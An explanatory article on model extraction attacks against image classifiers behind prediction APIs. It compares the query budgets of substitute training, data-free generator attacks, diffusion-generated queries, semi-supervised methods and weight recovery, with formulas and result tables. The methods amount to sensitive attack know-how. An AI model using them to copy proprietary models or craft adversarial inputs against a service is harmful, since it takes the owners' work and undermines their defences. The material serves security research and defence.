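# Query budgets for model extraction: training on predictions versus recovering weights

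## What is model extraction, and what does a query budget measure?

Model extraction, or model stealing, is an attack in which someone who can use a machine-learning model but cannot see inside it tries to build a copy. Many companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access through an interface that accepts an input and returns a prediction. Any customer can collect inputs and their predictions, which together reveal information about the model.

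The model under attack is called the victim. The attacker's copy is called the substitute, though many papers say "student" or "surrogate". A query is one input sent to the victim and the output it returns, and a query budget is the number of queries an attacker can make, or needs to reach a stated result.

Attackers can use a query budget in two broad ways. A prediction-only attack trains a substitute to imitate the victim's outputs, while weight recovery tries to compute or read out the victim's internal numbers. The choice depends partly on the attacker's motive. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes two motives. A thief wants the model's abilities without paying for the data and training, and can accept a copy that makes different mistakes. An attacker on reconnaissance wants a private copy to study, for instance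 to find inputs that will fool the victim or to test whether a given record was in its training data, and often needs the copy to make the same mistakes as the victim.

### A small victim

One of the networks that Jagielski and colleagues attacked is small enough to use as an example throughout. It recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the network takes in 784 numbers. Its first layer has 16 neurons. Each neuron multiplies each pixel by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total z through a function called ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The second layer uses its own weights and biases to combine the 16 results into ten numbers, one for each digit. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The first layer has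 784 × 16 + 16 parameters and the second has 16 × 10 + 10, for a total of 12,730, which Jagielski and colleagues round to 12,500.

Because such a network uses ReLU, its ten outputs change along straight lines as the input changes, and those lines bend only where a neuron's total crosses zero, switching the neuron on or off.

Training sets a network's parameters, starting from initial values that are usually random. At each step, the network processes a small batch of labelled images, a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels, and gradient descent shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This repeats thousands of times. A substitute is trained the same way, with the victim's outputs in place of the correct labels. Two training runs on the same data can produce different parameters because the initial values and the order of the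 batches differ.

### What one query returns

Services differ in how much they reveal per query. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels, shown here with invented numbers for one image of a 7.

| Output | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|
| Hard label | 7 |
| Label and score | 7 (0.90) |
| Top-k scores, with k = 3 | 7 (0.90), 1 (0.06), 9 (0.03) |
| All scores | ten probabilities that add up to 1 |
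| Logits | ten raw numbers, such as 6.0 for 7, 3.3 for 1 and 2.6 for 9 |

Logits are the last layer's outputs. To turn them into scores, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all ten. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the scores unchanged, so a full set of exact scores determines the logits up to that constant.

The outputs at the top and bottom of the table differ greatly in how much information they can carry. A hard label chosen from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10), while ten logits in 64-bit precision can carry up to 640. Some attacks need the extra detail. For example, Jagielski and colleagues' weight recovery attack requires 64-bit logits and fails if the service returns only labels.

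### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

"A copy" can mean several things, and Jagielski and colleagues separate three goals. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the substitute classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which substitute and victim give the same label, right or wrong. Functional equivalence means that the two agree on every possible input. With f for the victim, g for the substitute, and N test inputs x with correct labels y, the first two are:

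- accuracy = (number of test inputs with g(x) = y) / N
- fidelity = (number of test inputs with g(x) = f(x)) / N

A one-dimensional example shows how they can differ. Suppose the task is to sort numbers between 0 and 10 into "low" and "high", and the correct dividing line is 5. The victim model has learned to divide them at 6 instead. The test inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4.5, 5.5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The victim misclassifies only 5.5, so its accuracy is 90%.

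A substitute with its line at 5 scores 100% on accuracy and 90% on fidelity because it doesn't repeat the victim's one mistake. A substitute with its line at 6.5 scores 90% on accuracy and 100% on fidelity because it gives the victim's label on all ten inputs, including the wrong one. But functional equivalence requires a line at exactly 6, and this substitute disagrees with the victim on 6.2, which is not in the test.

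A fidelity figure therefore depends on the inputs used to measure it. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, trained substitutes for a far larger MNIST classifier (about 3.2 million parameters), using only hard labels and a budget of 102,400 queries. With one standard attack, the substitute agreed with the victim on 96% of the test images but only 60% of random-noise images. The lower figure matters a good deal to anyone who claims to have recovered the victim's function, though hardly at all to a thief who wants to read digits.

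### Why the exact weights stay out of reach

Even the strictest form of extraction cannot recover the victim's exact parameters from queries, because many different sets of parameters compute the same function.

If you double the incoming weights and bias of one of the 16 hidden neurons in the MNIST network, its output doubles too, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If you then halve the neuron's outgoing weights, the second layer receives the same input as before, so no query can detect the change. Any other positive factor works in place of 2. Queries also can't detect the order of the neurons, because swapping two of them along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves every output the same. Sixteen neurons can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Reordering applies to many kinds of network, but rescaling relies on ReLU or a function that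 behaves like it, as *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) explains.

An attacker can therefore recover at most one member of a family of equivalent networks. This limit is harmless in practice because every member behaves identically, but it barely reduces the number of values the attacker must recover. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that when the input and every hidden layer have at least two neurons, the number of independent directions in which the function can vary is exactly the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. The MNIST network has 12,730 parameters and 12,714 such directions.

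Every such architecture has a region of parameter settings that the function determines completely, up to rescaling and reordering. But Grillo and Montúfar also constructed networks with further, hidden redundancy, in which no neuron is superfluous and the parameters can still change without affecting the function. For those victims, even perfect knowledge of the outputs leaves more than scale and order undetermined.

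### What the count leaves out

Jagielski and colleagues needed about 150,000 queries (2 to the power 17.2) to recover the small MNIST network, and the result agreed with the victim on all 10,000 test images. That count covers only part of what an attack uses. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the query budget among an attacker's resources, along with computing power, time, data for training the substitute, and access to side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its power use. An attacker who is short of one resource can often make up for it with another.

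Data are the most important case. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) worked out the dollar costs for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They modelled the cost of a dataset as the number of examples times the cost of collecting and labelling each one. At 4 cents a label, an honest developer pays $2,400 to label the whole set. An attacker who sends 20 million synthetic images to the victim spends less than that only if a query costs under $0.00012. An attacker who already has 3,000 images of the right kind, and queries only those, breaks even at 80 cents a query.

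By query count alone, the second attack is more than 6,000 times as efficient. Much of the difference comes from the 3,000 images, which are not included in the count. Shafran and colleagues assume these are easy to get because anyone can collect pictures of cats and trucks from the internet. That assumption would be hard to defend for medical scans, and the comparison could come out differently. Labelled images are even more useful, because an attacker with enough of them can train a model directly and may not need the victim model at all.

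The substitute's initial weights are another hidden contribution. A substitute that starts from a model trained on millions of public photographs has less to learn from the victim. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that 29 did not state the substitute's initial weights.

Side-channel attacks use a different unit, the trace, which is one physical measurement taken while the victim processes one input. Collecting a trace requires access to the hardware or something close to it, so a thousand traces are not equivalent to a thousand API calls.

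A query count depends on which queries are included. Moshruba and Parsa count every query made during the attack, including repeats of the same image, but not those made afterwards to evaluate the substitute. This is reasonable for research, but a real attacker who wanted to know the substitute's fidelity on 10,000 test images would need 10,000 more queries. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend including at least the queries that label a validation set (data held back to check progress during training). They also warn against confusing a budget, meaning an outside limit set by price, rate limits or monitoring, with the number of queries an attack needs. Many published figures are limits that the researchers chose, and the attack may have stopped improving long before it reached them.

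### Comparing budgets

These differences make it unsafe to rank attacks by comparing query counts across papers. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted their 47 papers by what the attacker knows: four kinds of data, three kinds of output, and whether the substitute shares the victim's architecture. None of the resulting 24 settings has more than 11 papers, and a quarter are empty. In their view, only attacks in the same setting can be compared fairly.

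Dividing the query count by the size of the model or its training set helps a little. For the small MNIST network, 150,000 queries come to 12 per parameter, or 2.5 per training image. Oliynyk and colleagues favour such ratios because they put the count in proportion to the difficulty of the target. The ratios still don't account for data or output type.

Queries vary in how much they reveal and how much computation they require. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, September 2026) reviews attacks that exploit explanations, the extra outputs some services provide to show why a model made a decision. One kind of explanation, a gradient, lists how strongly each pixel affects the output. In an experiment by Milli and colleagues that the review discusses, a substitute for an MNIST classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Other explanations require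 the service to run its model many times per request. Oksuz and colleagues want papers to report the number of requests and, where possible, the number of model runs involved. They decline to rank extraction methods across papers.

Their remedy is to plot fidelity against the number of queries throughout an attack, and to compare attacks by how many queries each needs to reach the same fidelity. Each comparison should vary only the factor under study, whether data, output type, architecture or query strategy, and keep the others fixed.

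Moshruba and Parsa provide curves of this kind. When they attacked an ordinary MNIST classifier, fidelity on test images was about 72% after 100 queries, 89.8% after 800 and 96% after 102,400. The last six points or so took 127 times as many queries as everything before them. They ran the same attack on a spiking network, whose neurons exchange discrete pulses and whose output for a given image can vary from one query to the next. Average fidelity in that attack peaked at 89.6% after 12,800 queries. Reaching 90% fidelity therefore takes a little over 800 queries against the ordinary classifier, while the attack on the spiking network never reaches it on this curve.

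The fidelity threshold has to be absolute. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), one of the more careful comparisons available, tests twelve attacks on graph neural networks (models for data such as social or product networks) with shared queries and budgets, and also records running time and memory. But it measures query efficiency as the budget at which each attack reaches 90% of its own best fidelity, so an attack whose best fidelity is 50% passes the mark at 45%. This is useful for showing how soon an attack levels off, but it doesn't show how many queries a good copy requires.

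Fidelity does not always rise with more queries. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) reports that, in tests on language models, fidelity fell sharply for two of four attacks at the largest budget, 10,000 queries. Reporting only the result at that budget would overstate how many queries these attacks need and understate the fidelity they can reach.

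## How many queries does it take to train a substitute without data from the victim's domain?

For an attacker with no data from the victim's domain, the number of queries needed depends largely on where the inputs come from. Against small image classifiers, about 50,000 queries with unrelated photographs can produce a good substitute, while attacks that generate all their images from scratch have used 2 million to 30 million. Using a pretrained image generator reduces the number to thousands, mainly because the generator already contains much of the information about the victim's domain that the attacker lacks.

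### The query-train loop

Prediction-only attacks mostly follow one iterative procedure, which *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes in general form. The same procedure works against language models, with prompts as the inputs.

1. The attacker collects seed inputs, which may be real images or random noise.
2. The attacker sends them to the victim and stores each input with its output.
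3. The attacker chooses an architecture and training settings for the substitute and trains it on the stored pairs.
4. The attacker makes or selects new inputs, usually with the help of the current substitute.
5. The attacker sends these to the victim, adds the answers to the store and trains the substitute again. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

Training itself uses no queries, so the attacker can reuse the stored pairs as often as needed and compare training settings on them, for instance by holding back a fifth of the pairs to check the substitute's predictions. Juuti and colleagues tuned their substitutes this way and also changed how they generated new inputs. On two datasets, their attacks were up to 46 percentage points more accurate than earlier ones.

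### Enlarging a handful of seeds

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) started their attack with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, ten of each kind. Their target was a classifier that MetaMind, a commercial service, had trained on MNIST digits they uploaded. It had 94.97% accuracy and returned only hard labels. The drawn digits are, strictly speaking, in-domain data, but anyone could make them in a few minutes.

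The new inputs come from the old ones. For each image x that the victim has labelled y, the attacker computes how the substitute's output for class y changes with each pixel, and then moves every pixel a fixed step up or down according to the sign:

x′ = x + λ · sign(∂F_y(x)/∂x)

Here F_y is the substitute's output for class y, and the step λ is 0.1 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The aim is to sample where the output changes fastest, since those regions need the most examples. The derivatives come from the substitute, so the attacker needs no queries to find the direction and one query to label each new image.

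Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 seeds become 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 labelled images after six rounds. The substitute trained on them classified 67.0% of MNIST test images correctly. When Papernot and colleagues started from 150 real MNIST images instead, the substitute reached 81.2% after six rounds, or 9,600 queries by the same formula. It had already reached 80.4% after four rounds, or 2,400 queries, so quadrupling the number of queries added 0.8 percentage points.

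To avoid this exponential growth, Papernot and colleagues also tried doubling the set for only the first few rounds, then making new images from a fixed-size random sample of it in each later round. With 100 seeds, three doublings followed by three rounds of 400 new images would take 2,000 queries in total instead of 6,400. They found that this sampling reduced accuracy only slightly.

An accuracy of 81% is poor for MNIST, but Papernot and colleagues wanted adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. They altered digits to fool the substitute and sent them to MetaMind's model, which misclassified up to 84.24% of them. A rough copy of the victim's decision boundaries was enough for this, but an attacker who wants a working classifier would need a better source of images.

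### Photographs of other things

Random noise is the simplest source of queries, and it works surprisingly well on easy tasks. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) used random images to query a classifier for SVHN, a set of house-number digits from street photographs, and got a substitute with over 84% accuracy. The method fails on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, trucks and aeroplanes. In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) got 10% accuracy there from noise, the same as random guessing.

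Real photographs do much better, even when they come from outside the victim's domain. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) drew their queries from large public collections, including 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. The victim returns its score for every class, and the substitute trains to match those scores. The attacker doesn't need to know what the victim's classes mean.

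Orekondy and colleagues chose four victim models, which recognise general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and degrees of diabetic eye disease. ImageNet contains 42% of the object classes, 15% of the indoor scenes, 1% of the bird species and none of the disease grades. They also made what they considered a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

A bird classifier's response to a photograph of a sofa can help train a substitute because its 200 scores depend on the colours, textures and shapes that the network has learned to detect. A substitute that reproduces the classifier's scores on tens of thousands of varied photographs has probably learned to detect many of the same features.

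Pre-training also gives the substitute a head start. Orekondy and colleagues began with a substitute already trained on ImageNet, and their victims had started from ImageNet weights too. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examined the attack, also builds the substitute on a public pre-trained network.

How far the photographs may stray from the victim's domain depends on the task. Truong and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.5% accuracy:

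| Images sent to the CIFAR-10 victim | Best accuracy of the substitute |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 other classes) | 93.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 37.2% |

CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 come from the same collection of small web images, so the first row is close to a best case for the attacker. An attacker who can find a dataset this similar to the victim's has little need for a more sophisticated method.

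Shafran and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave an attacker a little in-domain data and then added ImageNet queries. The extra queries helped most when the victim model classified indoor scenes or general objects, and less when it classified birds, whose classes overlap least with ImageNet's.

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses this attack as one of two standard attacks, but with queries from the victim's domain.

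### Choosing which photographs to send

A pool of a million photographs is far larger than most query budgets. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which uses the same 1.2 million ImageNet images, tests budgets from 100 to 30,000 queries. The attacker can choose images at random, but may waste queries on irrelevant ones, for instance by sending thousands of photos of dogs to a bird classifier.

Orekondy and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive strategy as well. It arranges the pool's categories in a tree, picks a category, sends some of its images and computes a reward from the victim's scores. Categories that earn high rewards become more likely to come up again. The reward has up to three parts:

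- Certainty is the gap between the victim's two highest scores. An image with scores of 0.85 and 0.05 earns 0.80, while one with 0.12 and 0.10 earns 0.02. A confident answer suggests that the image resembles the victim's training data.
- Diversity rewards a spread of predicted classes, so that the attack doesn't settle on one category that the victim finds easy.
- Disagreement rewards images on which the substitute's output is still far from the victim's.

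Orekondy and colleagues report that this improved query efficiency in certain settings, which is a modest claim.

*INVERSENET* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) selects its first images without querying the victim. It starts from a few random images and repeatedly adds those that differ most from everything already chosen, so that a small set covers the whole pool. It trains a first substitute on the victim's outputs for this set, then uses that substitute to find images that it classifies with confidence, which takes no further queries. The victim's outputs for those images are used to train a second network that maps scores to images. This network produces rough likenesses of the victim's training data, which become the last batch of queries.

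Both methods favour images that a model classifies confidently. An older attack, which Juuti and colleagues describe, instead uses a quarter of its budget on random points and the rest on points close to the substitute's decision boundary. The two rules probably suit different stages. An attacker with an unrelated pool must first find images that the victim confidently assigns to its classes. Boundary points become useful once the substitute has learned roughly the right classes.

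An attacker can also extract more from each photograph, but this can take many more queries. In *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) measure how the victim's output changes when they alter parts of an image, and train the substitute to respond in the same way. Testing every pixel would take more than 100,000 queries per photograph, so they alter patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which takes on the order of 100. With 10,000 photographs they match what the next-best method achieves with at least 20,000, but they use roughly a million queries, compared with roughly 20,000 for the other method if it sends each photograph once.

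Choosing queries carefully from a pool of images can't make up for the kinds of images the pool lacks. Gong and colleagues expect only incremental gains from adding public images that differ from the victim's training data, and Truong and colleagues' results with house numbers and handwritten digits suggest the same.

### Training a generator against the victim

If no suitable photographs exist, the attacker can try to invent inputs. Truong and colleagues and Kariyappa and colleagues developed this approach at about the same time. Both use a second network, a generator, that turns a list of random numbers into an image. The attacker sends the image to the victim, runs it through the substitute and measures how far the two outputs differ. In the version by Truong and colleagues, the disagreement is

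L = |v₁ − s₁| + |v₂ − s₂| + … + |v_K − s_K|

where v and s are the logits of victim and substitute for the K classes. Training adjusts the substitute to make L smaller and the generator to make L larger. As the substitute improves on one kind of image, the generator shifts towards images on which it is still wrong.

Updating the substitute is straightforward because the victim's output serves as the target. Updating the generator is harder, because the attacker needs to know how L depends on the image's pixels and how those pixels depend on the generator's parameters. The attacker can compute the second derivative directly, since the generator is its own network. The first depends on the victim's weights, which are hidden, so the attacker has to estimate it by querying the victim.

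The experiment consists of nudging the image and querying again. Suppose that L is 2.000 for the original image and 2.003 after a shift of 0.001 in some random direction u. The slope in that direction is 0.003 / 0.001 = 3, so moving the image that way increases the disagreement. Averaged over m random directions, the estimate is

gradient ≈ (1/m) Σ d · [L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)] / ε · uᵢ

where d is the number of values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10) and ε is the size of the nudge. Each image costs m + 1 queries: one for the original and one for each nudge. Testing all 3,072 values separately would cost 3,073.

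Each round updates the generator n_G times and the substitute n_S times, using a batch of B images for each update. A round therefore takes B × (n_G(m + 1) + n_S) queries. Both attacks update the generator once and the substitute five times per round.

| | Truong and colleagues | Kariyappa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images per batch (B) | 256 | 128 |
| Nudges per image (m) | 1 | 10 |
| Queries to update the generator | 512 | 1,408 |
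| Queries to update the substitute | 1,280 | 640 |
| Queries per round | 1,792 | 2,048 |
| Default budget for CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 30 million |

At these rates, 20 million queries pay for about 11,000 rounds and 30 million for about 14,600.

Truong and colleagues used 2 million queries to train a substitute with 95.2% accuracy on SVHN, compared with 96.2% for the victim. On CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 88.1% with 20 million queries and 89.9% with 30 million, compared with 95.5% for the victim. Twenty million queries is 400 for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images used to train the victim.

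One nudge per image gives a very poor estimate of the gradient, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the true one. The estimate still falls on the correct side of perpendicular, which is enough to train the substitute. When Truong and colleagues reversed half of the estimates at random, the substitute never exceeded 20% accuracy. More nudges improved the estimates but used more queries overall. Reaching 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 took about 10 million queries with one nudge per image and 20 million with ten. Kariyappa and colleagues found the same trade-off on simple tasks, but on CIFAR-10 their attack did better with ten nudges than with fewer.

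Gradient estimation therefore uses only part of the query budget. With one nudge per image it takes 29%, which leaves more than 14 million of the 20 million queries for training the substitute. Kariyappa and colleagues also repeated their attack with exact gradients, which they could compute because they owned the victim. Accuracy rose by 3.8% on average at reduced budgets and hardly at all at 30 million queries. The larger problem seems to be that the substitute has to learn about cats and trucks from images that contain neither, because the generator starts untrained and never sees a real photograph.

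Kariyappa and colleagues ran the four sources of queries against the same victims. Their results, as accuracy in per cent, are the closest thing to a controlled comparison:

| Victim's task | Victim | Noise | 100 seeds, enlarged | Another image set | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 91.0 | 37.6 | 62.7 | 47.3 | 82.9 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.3 | 77.7 | 17.2 | 92.8 | 94.3 |
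| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.4 | 18.6 | 12.8 | 89.9 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 10.0 | 25.1 | 82.6 | 89.9 |

The generator produced the best substitute on three of the four tasks, but it used 30 million queries on each, while the attack with another image set used only that set's 50,000 or 60,000 training images. On traffic signs, CIFAR-10 photographs gave a slightly better substitute than the generator with one six-hundredth of the queries. The generator's only clear lead was on clothing, where the other image set was handwritten digits. The enlarged seed sets did badly on every task except clothing, partly because the new images were too similar to the seeds, according to Kariyappa and colleagues.

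These results are also somewhat fragile. When Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce the rival attack on CIFAR-10, they reached only 45.6%, using a different victim and 20 million queries. They worked from the published description because they did not have access to the code. They also say that their own results can be sensitive to training settings, and that their budgets leave out the queries spent finding good ones. That omission is more serious here than for an attack with photographs, where the victim's stored answers can train any number of substitutes. The generator's images depend on the current substitute, so each new attempt needs new queries.

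Data-free attacks are also harder on larger images. Zhao and colleagues ran five such attacks on classifiers of birds and indoor scenes, with ten runs of each. The attacks used between 1.6 million and 5.8 million queries and reached 49% to 56% accuracy. Between one and four runs in ten failed because the generator collapsed, a known weakness of this type of training. If a failed run uses as many queries as a successful one, a 5.8-million-query attack that fails four times in ten needs about 9.6 million queries per success. In the same work, the strongest rival method that used real data reached 56.4% on birds with 20,000 real photographs.

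Truong and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by first training a mediocre substitute on whatever photographs are available, then improving it with a generator. The substitute would then give the generator a useful signal from the start.

### When the victim returns only labels

The generator attacks described so far need scores. Changing an input by 0.001 might move a score from 0.900 to 0.901, which reveals a slope, but it almost never changes the label. If the victim returns only labels, its output is constant around nearly every input, so the estimated gradient contains no information about the victim.

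Later attacks avoid this by giving the generator an objective that the attacker can compute alone. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes one by Sanyal and colleagues, in which the generator learns to make images that resemble a reference set and that the substitute assigns evenly across the classes. Neither condition involves the victim, so all queries can be used to label images for the substitute. The reference set consists of random shapes on coloured backgrounds, and *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* objects that using it means the attack is no longer truly data-free.

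Its own solution is to train two substitutes and a generator that produces images on which they disagree. If the two substitutes give an image different labels, at least one of them must differ from the victim, so the image is worth a query. The attacker has full access to both substitutes and can compute the gradients exactly without querying the victim.

*CaBaGe* (2024) uses several generators, keeps the classes balanced and sends the victim only a selection of the generated images. When the victim returned scores, the substitute reached 75.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 77.52%. *CaBaGe* also reports better results than earlier data-free attacks when the victim returns only labels. Data-free extraction can evidently produce very accurate substitutes, but it still needs many queries.

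The substitute also learns less per query from labels than from scores. If a bird classifier receives a photograph of a sofa, the label "crow" is almost meaningless, but the full list of 200 scores still reflects what the network detected. The difference is much smaller when the images resemble the victim's domain, because the label is then usually correct and contains most of what a classifier needs to learn. Juuti and colleagues, whose attacks start from natural in-domain seeds, found that labels were enough for high accuracy and that scores mainly helped adversarial examples transfer to the victim. Shafran and colleagues compared scores, victim labels and true labels, and concluded that the victim is useful mostly as a source of labels.

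### Queries from a ready-made image generator

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, replace the purpose-built generator with a public diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in many small steps, guided by a text description. They prompt it with "a photo of a" followed by each class name, train a substitute on the results, and send a sample of the images to the victim for hard labels. They query the victim only for these labels, once per image.

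Shi and colleagues used 5,000 queries to train a substitute with 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against a victim with 93.9%. They compare this with five earlier data-free attacks, which all stayed below 13% on the same budget. The comparison favors the new method because the attacks by Truong and colleagues and Kariyappa and colleagues use around 2,000 queries per round at their original settings, so a budget of 5,000 stops them before they finish a third round.

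Larger budgets allow a fairer comparison. With 200,000 queries, Shi and colleagues reached 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from labels alone. Truong and colleagues used 20 million queries and full scores to reach 88.1%, although their victim was slightly more accurate. On these figures, the diffusion model reduces the number of queries about a hundredfold.

The substitute reached most of that accuracy without the victim. It scored 80.6% before sending any queries, because the class names in the prompts already labeled the generated images. The first 5,000 queries added about one point, and 200,000 added about seven. (Shi and colleagues give 87% for 5,000 queries in one passage, which would make the early gain larger.) Queries helped more on CIFAR-100, where 150,000 of them raised the substitute's accuracy from 45.5% to 60.5%. The victim scored 79.9% there.

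The source of a substitute's accuracy matters little to an attacker who only wants a working classifier. It matters more for reconnaissance, because a substitute trained without queries contains no information about this particular victim, and its mistakes are not learned from the victim's.

The method also depends on class names that the diffusion model can turn into matching images, such as "church" or "parachute." It is much harder to use against a victim that sorts retinal scans into five grades of disease, since the attacker may not know what the grades mean and a general-purpose generator may not be able to produce images of them.

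## How far do public in-domain data cut the number of queries?

An attacker who has many unlabelled images from the victim's domain may need only a few hundred queries to copy a small image classifier. Jagielski and colleagues used 250 queries to reach about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a data-free attack reached with 20 million. But their unlabelled images were the victim's own training set, and public images that only resemble it reduce the number of queries much less. Someone who already has the right images may also gain little by stealing the model.

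### How unlabelled images stand in for queries

In the earlier task of sorting numbers between 0 and 10 into "low" and "high", nearly all real inputs might lie between 1 and 3 or between 7 and 9. An attacker who doesn't know this has to search the whole range for the dividing line, but one with a thousand unlabelled inputs can see two clusters and needs only one query in each. If each cluster belongs to a single class, those two answers label all thousand inputs.

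Photographs don't cluster as neatly by their pixels, because two pictures of cats can differ more than a picture of a cat and one of a dog. The network first has to learn features that group the cats together. Semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled and many unlabelled examples, can learn most of those features from the unlabelled photographs, so the attacker needs the victim model's predictions mainly to label the groups.

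Jagielski and colleagues tested two semi-supervised methods, both developed for ordinary training. The first, MixMatch, combines guessed labels, small alterations of the images (augmentation) and regularisation, meaning measures that stop a network from fitting its few labels too closely. It works roughly as follows:

1. It makes several versions of each unlabelled image, for instance by flipping or shifting it, and averages the substitute's current scores over them.
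2. It sharpens the average by raising each score to a power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With squares, scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. These are the guessed label.
3. It blends pairs of images, labelled and unlabelled, and blends their labels in the same proportion. This discourages the substitute from changing its answer abruptly between one example and the next.
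4. It trains the substitute on the blends and repeats the process, so the guesses improve as the substitute does.

None of these steps queries the victim. The only queries are those that label the small starting set.

The second method adds a rotation loss. It shows the network each image four times, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and trains a second output layer to predict the rotation. A network can hardly tell that a dog is upside down without detecting legs and heads, and the ordinary classifier shares all the earlier layers, so it can use the same features. For N images, the loss is

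L_R = (1/4N) Σᵢ Σⱼ H(f(Rⱼ(xᵢ)), j)

where Rⱼ(xᵢ) is image i in rotation j, f gives the scores for the four rotations, and H is the cross-entropy, which is small when the correct rotation has a high score. The attacker knows the rotation of every image, so this loss needs no labels at all.

### Sixteen times fewer queries

Jagielski and colleagues trained one victim model on CIFAR-10 (95.75% accuracy) and another on the SVHN house numbers (97.36%). They attacked each with and without MixMatch, five times per setting. The table shows the substitute's accuracy in per cent.

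| Task | Unlabelled images | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | not used | 53.35 | 73.47 | 86.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98 | 90.63 | 93.29 |
| SVHN | not used | 79.25 | 89.47 | 94.25 |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82 | 96.87 | 97.07 |

On both tasks, MixMatch with 250 queries is more accurate than ordinary training with 4,000. Without the unlabelled images, an attacker would therefore need more than 16 times as many queries to match its accuracy. Fidelity follows the same pattern, and on CIFAR-10 it is 88.79% with MixMatch at 250 queries and 87.37% with ordinary training at 4,000.

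Queries beyond the first 250 improve accuracy much less. Going from 250 to 4,000 adds 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 on SVHN, where the substitute ends up 0.29 points below its victim.

The ImageNet experiment was larger and the gains were smaller. The victim had 193 million parameters and had learned from a billion Instagram photographs. It put the correct class first for 84.2% of ImageNet test images and among its top five for 97.2%. The attacker sent it about 130,000 ImageNet photographs, a tenth of the public training set, and used the rest unlabelled for the rotation loss. Because ImageNet comes with labels, Jagielski and colleagues could also train the same network without querying the victim. These are the top-five accuracies of the larger of their two substitutes:

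| Source of the 130,000 labels | Without rotation loss | With rotation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Public ImageNet labels, no queries | 83.50% | 85.10% |
| The victim's scores | 84.81% | 86.17% |

Either improvement alone adds between one and two points, with the rotation loss adding slightly more than the victim's scores. On the smaller substitute, the rotation loss made almost no difference when the labels came from the victim. The best substitute reached 64.5% top-1 accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a network trained on the public labels with the rotation loss. After 130,000 queries, the best substitute was still nearly 20 points below the victim. Jagielski and colleagues expected this gap to narrow as semi-supervised methods for ImageNet matured.

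### Does an attacker with the right images need a victim?

In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiments, the attacker had every image from the victim's training set but not the labels. A real attacker would rarely have those images. They match the victim's domain perfectly, and the victim was trained on their correct labels, so the labels it returns are probably more reliable than they would be for new images.

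Shafran and colleagues argue that much of the literature depends on assumptions like this one. They describe an attacker by the in-domain data it holds, the other data it can send, and its strategy for choosing queries. Published attacks vary all three, so it is hard to tell whether a good result comes from a clever strategy or from good data.

To isolate the effect of the data, they gave an attacker a random sample of the victim's training set and no strategy. On CIFAR-10, a substitute trained on a tenth of the images reached 79.21% accuracy, and one trained on half of them reached 92.09%, compared with 95.54% for the victim. The results were similar on MNLI, a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A tenth of the data gave 77.85% accuracy and half gave 81.94%, compared with 83.64% for the victim.

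They then filled the rest of the budget with other inputs, up to the size of the original training set. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who had 1% of the training images, about 500, and also sent images of house numbers reached 75.33%. An attacker who had 10% and sent nothing else did better with a tenth as many queries. Queries from outside the domain helped a lot when the attacker had almost no in-domain data, but added at most 1.4 points when the attacker had half of the training set.

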